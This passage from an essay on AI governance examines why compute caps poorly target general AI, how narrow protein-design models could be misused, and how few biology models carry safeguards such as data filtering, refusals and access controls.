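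The cap may be better at sparing narrow tools than at stopping dangerous general systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out eight months after GPT-5 and scores about the same on Epoch AI's combined index of capability (149.7 against 150.0), but it used about a seventh of the computation. If developers keep reducing the computation needed, a system with all three of Aguirre's properties could eventually fall below a fixed cap, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

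Computation is also a poor measure of generality. According to Epoch AI, the first two models to use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and language models reached that level two years later. A limit at that level in 2017 would have blocked only programs that played Go.

A cap would affect hybrid systems through their LLMs. If the cap were low enough, AlphaEvolve could use only the LLMs the law still allowed, while AlphaFold could keep improving.

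### Narrow systems that people could misuse

A tool that does exactly what its user asks can still cause great harm if the user intends it. Aguirre concedes this and compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger. Drexler also lists helping bad actors among the risks of AI services.

Models that design proteins and other biological molecules are the clearest example. A model that can propose a protein to block a virus might also help someone design a harmful protein, and it doesn't have to be general or autonomous to do so. Someone would still have to make the molecule and test whether it works, which would slow down a weapon as it slows down a medicine. But any advance that speeds up this work for medicine could weaken that protection.

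In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov reported on a set of more than 360 biology models and found that fewer than 3 per cent, or about ten, had any safeguard against misuse. They name four kinds:

- **Data filtering:** developers leave hazardous material out of the training data.
- **Risk evaluations:** developers test what harmful tasks the model could help with.
- **Refusals:** the system turns down dangerous requests.
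- **Access controls:** only approved people can use the model, or its riskier functions.

The most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the large protein model ESM3, tend to have more of these safeguards. Many of the others may be too limited to need any, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous models lack safeguards.

Refusals and access controls work only while the developer keeps control of the model. Once its weights are public, users can run it themselves and remove the refusals. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer because the model never learns it, although someone who had that material could train the model on it.

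Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on what developers can release, like those on the details of nuclear technology. This would hinder science. Researchers could test Boltz-2 thoroughly because it was open, but nobody outside Isomorphic can do the same with IsoDDE. Restricting only models that fail a risk evaluation would hinder science much less than restricting all biological software, but it would require far more evaluations than developers do now.

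A cap designed for general AI would miss these models because they need so little computation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that, to address this gap, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower threshold was more than ten times what AlphaFold 2 used, so a regulator who relied on computation alone could still overlook a small model with a dangerous ability.
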